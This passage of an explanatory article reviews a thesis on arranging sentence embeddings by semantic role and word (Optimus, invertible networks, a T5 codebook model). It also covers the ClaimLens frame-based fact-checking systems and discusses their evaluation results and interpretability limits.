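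Zhang made the moves between clusters without the invertible network. With the network, Zhang tested control mainly by interpolation, which decodes points on a straight line between two sentences. Between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", Optimus produced "human has a positive impact on a plant's survival" and "humans eat plants for food". The network trained with labels kept "require" at every step, with sentences such as "animals require water and food". However, when Zhang mapped points back and decoded them, the share of sentences that kept their role and word was on average one to three percentage points lower with labels than without.

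### One code for each token

A single vector for a whole sentence limits how precisely anyone can edit the sentence. Another model in the thesis, built on Google's T5, therefore represents each token by the nearest vector in a codebook of 10,000 learned vectors. Zhang gave the model "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal", then replaced the vector for "fish" in the second sentence with the one for "shark". The model produced "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal".

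This control is precise, but it is close to replacing a word. The thesis counts how many codebook entries each word-role pair uses, treating fewer entries as a sign of better separation. "Animal" uses three entries as ARG0 and three as ARG1, and the average, largest and smallest distances between the entries are the same for both roles. The model most likely uses the same three entries for both, which would mean that the codebook separates words but not their roles.

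The codebook made the model more legible but lowered its scores. On a test of drawing a conclusion from two statements, the codebook model scored 0.46 for overlap with the correct wording, against 0.57 for an ordinary T5 of the same size. On mathematical derivations it scored 0.76 against 0.97. It did far better than Optimus, which scored at most 0.08 on the first test, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who needs to edit the vectors, though plain T5 is better for someone who only wants correct answers.

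### What the thesis can show

The test sentences average about nine or ten words, and many follow a few patterns. Zhang notes that sentences with several clauses and idioms remain untested. The models are also small by current standards, and most of the work on roles uses BERT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of T5.

The labels are another source of error. Youm and colleagues measured the AllenNLP labeller at 86.7 F1 on a standard test set and report that the library has been in maintenance mode since December 2022. Simple science statements may be easier to label than that test set, but the labeller was also used to filter the generated sentences. If it regularly gives a phrase the wrong role, the network will learn the mistake and the error won't show up in the scores.

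Within these limits, the thesis shows that people can arrange a sentence space by role and word and use the arrangement to edit sentences. It is harder to say how much of that arrangement the autoencoder already had. An invertible network can't add information about a sentence, so any information it uses to separate sentences must already have been in the vector. But the network learned from the labels, so like any powerful probe it needs a control task, which here would use random clusters of the same sizes.

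Extending the result to an ordinary chatbot would be a much larger inference. A chatbot has a hidden state for every token, so it doesn't need to compress a whole sentence into 32 numbers, and its vectors haven't been trained to cluster around labels such as ARG0-animal. The thesis makes it more plausible that a transformer could work with such categories, but it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots already do.

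### A fact-checker that uses frames

Frames can also organise a larger program that includes a language model. *ClaimLens*, by Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues, describes a system that checks claims about votes in the US Congress. It uses a Vote frame with an Agent (who voted), an Issue (what the vote was about) and a Position (for or against). The frame comes from Arslan, Caraballo and colleagues, who wrote 11 new frames for fact-checking in *Modeling Factual Claims with Semantic Frames*, combined them with nine from FrameNet and annotated 2,540 sentences. Writing new frames is a practical way to fill gaps in FrameNet when the subject is this narrow.

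ClaimLens first extracts the frame elements from the claim. It looks up the Agent in a database of 12,677 members of Congress, using lists of nicknames to match "Sleepy Joe" to Joe Biden. It then searches for bills close in meaning to the Issue and retrieves the member's votes on them. Finally, a language model judges whether each vote supports or contradicts the claim and writes an explanation. For a claim about Marsha Blackburn, the user sees which member the system matched to her name and which bills it found, with a verdict such as "Refutes" for a bill. A user who sees the wrong person or an irrelevant bill can tell where the check went wrong.

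The developers tested the steps separately. The parser had few annotated sentences to learn from, so they created more by swapping elements between sentences and changing the order of elements. This raised its F1, averaged over the frame elements, from 61.3 to 70.8. Before that, it found the time in "Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War in 2002" but missed it in "In 2002, Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War". Only 21 of the test sentences were original annotated examples, and the rest seem to have been mostly recombinations, so the improvement may be smaller on real claims. They tested the bill search on 79 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had checked. All the methods that search by meaning found the right bill among their first ten results more often than keyword search did.

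In a later paper, *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics*, Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues (2025) measured how much frames help the search. They added 434 tables of OECD statistics, averaging almost 600,000 rows each. For "Japan has the 2nd highest life expectancy", the system searches for a table with the phrase "life expectancy", which fills the Dimension slot of a frame about rankings. Searching with selected frame elements instead of the whole claim improved recall by 14 per cent for votes and 11 per cent for statistics. The test sets had only 79 and 68 claims, so the gains amount to about 11 and 7 claims at most. These gains are still useful, and the change also makes the search easier to inspect.

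### Where the frame stops explaining

The frame explains the search step because the program uses the text of the Issue as its search query, so a different Issue gives a different search. The frame may not explain the verdict, because the language model receives the claim along with the evidence and can reach a verdict without reasoning in terms of Agent, Issue and Position.

Simple rules over frame elements would often give the wrong answer. If a claim reads "DeSantis voted against allowing abortions" and the record shows a vote for a ban, the Position is "against" and the vote is "for", yet the vote supports the claim. In the example about Japan, the claim ranks the country second for life expectancy, but it is first in the data. Devasier and colleagues think a good system should still call the claim true or mostly true, since its main point is that life expectancy in Japan is very high.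 That judgement may be sensible, but it does not come from the frame, which would only show that the two ranks differ.

The ClaimLens paper criticises other fact-checkers for generating explanations after the verdict, because a model may justify a wrong verdict or invent facts to support a right one. The same criticism applies to ClaimLens's own last step. A model that writes "this vote contradicts the claim because the bill would have banned abortion" may have decided on that basis, or it may have recognised a famous claim from its training data. One could test this by giving the model the same claim with different voting records and checking whether the verdict changes with the votes.

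The problem is greater for a program that labels the frames in an ordinary chatbot's answer and presents them as the reasons for it, because the program works from the text alone. If one chatbot recalls "Mary has the book" from a story it has memorised and another works it out from who gave what to whom, even a perfect labeller will assign both answers the same frame and roles. Labelling errors add to the problem, and even the best model that Devasier and colleagues trained made many of them.
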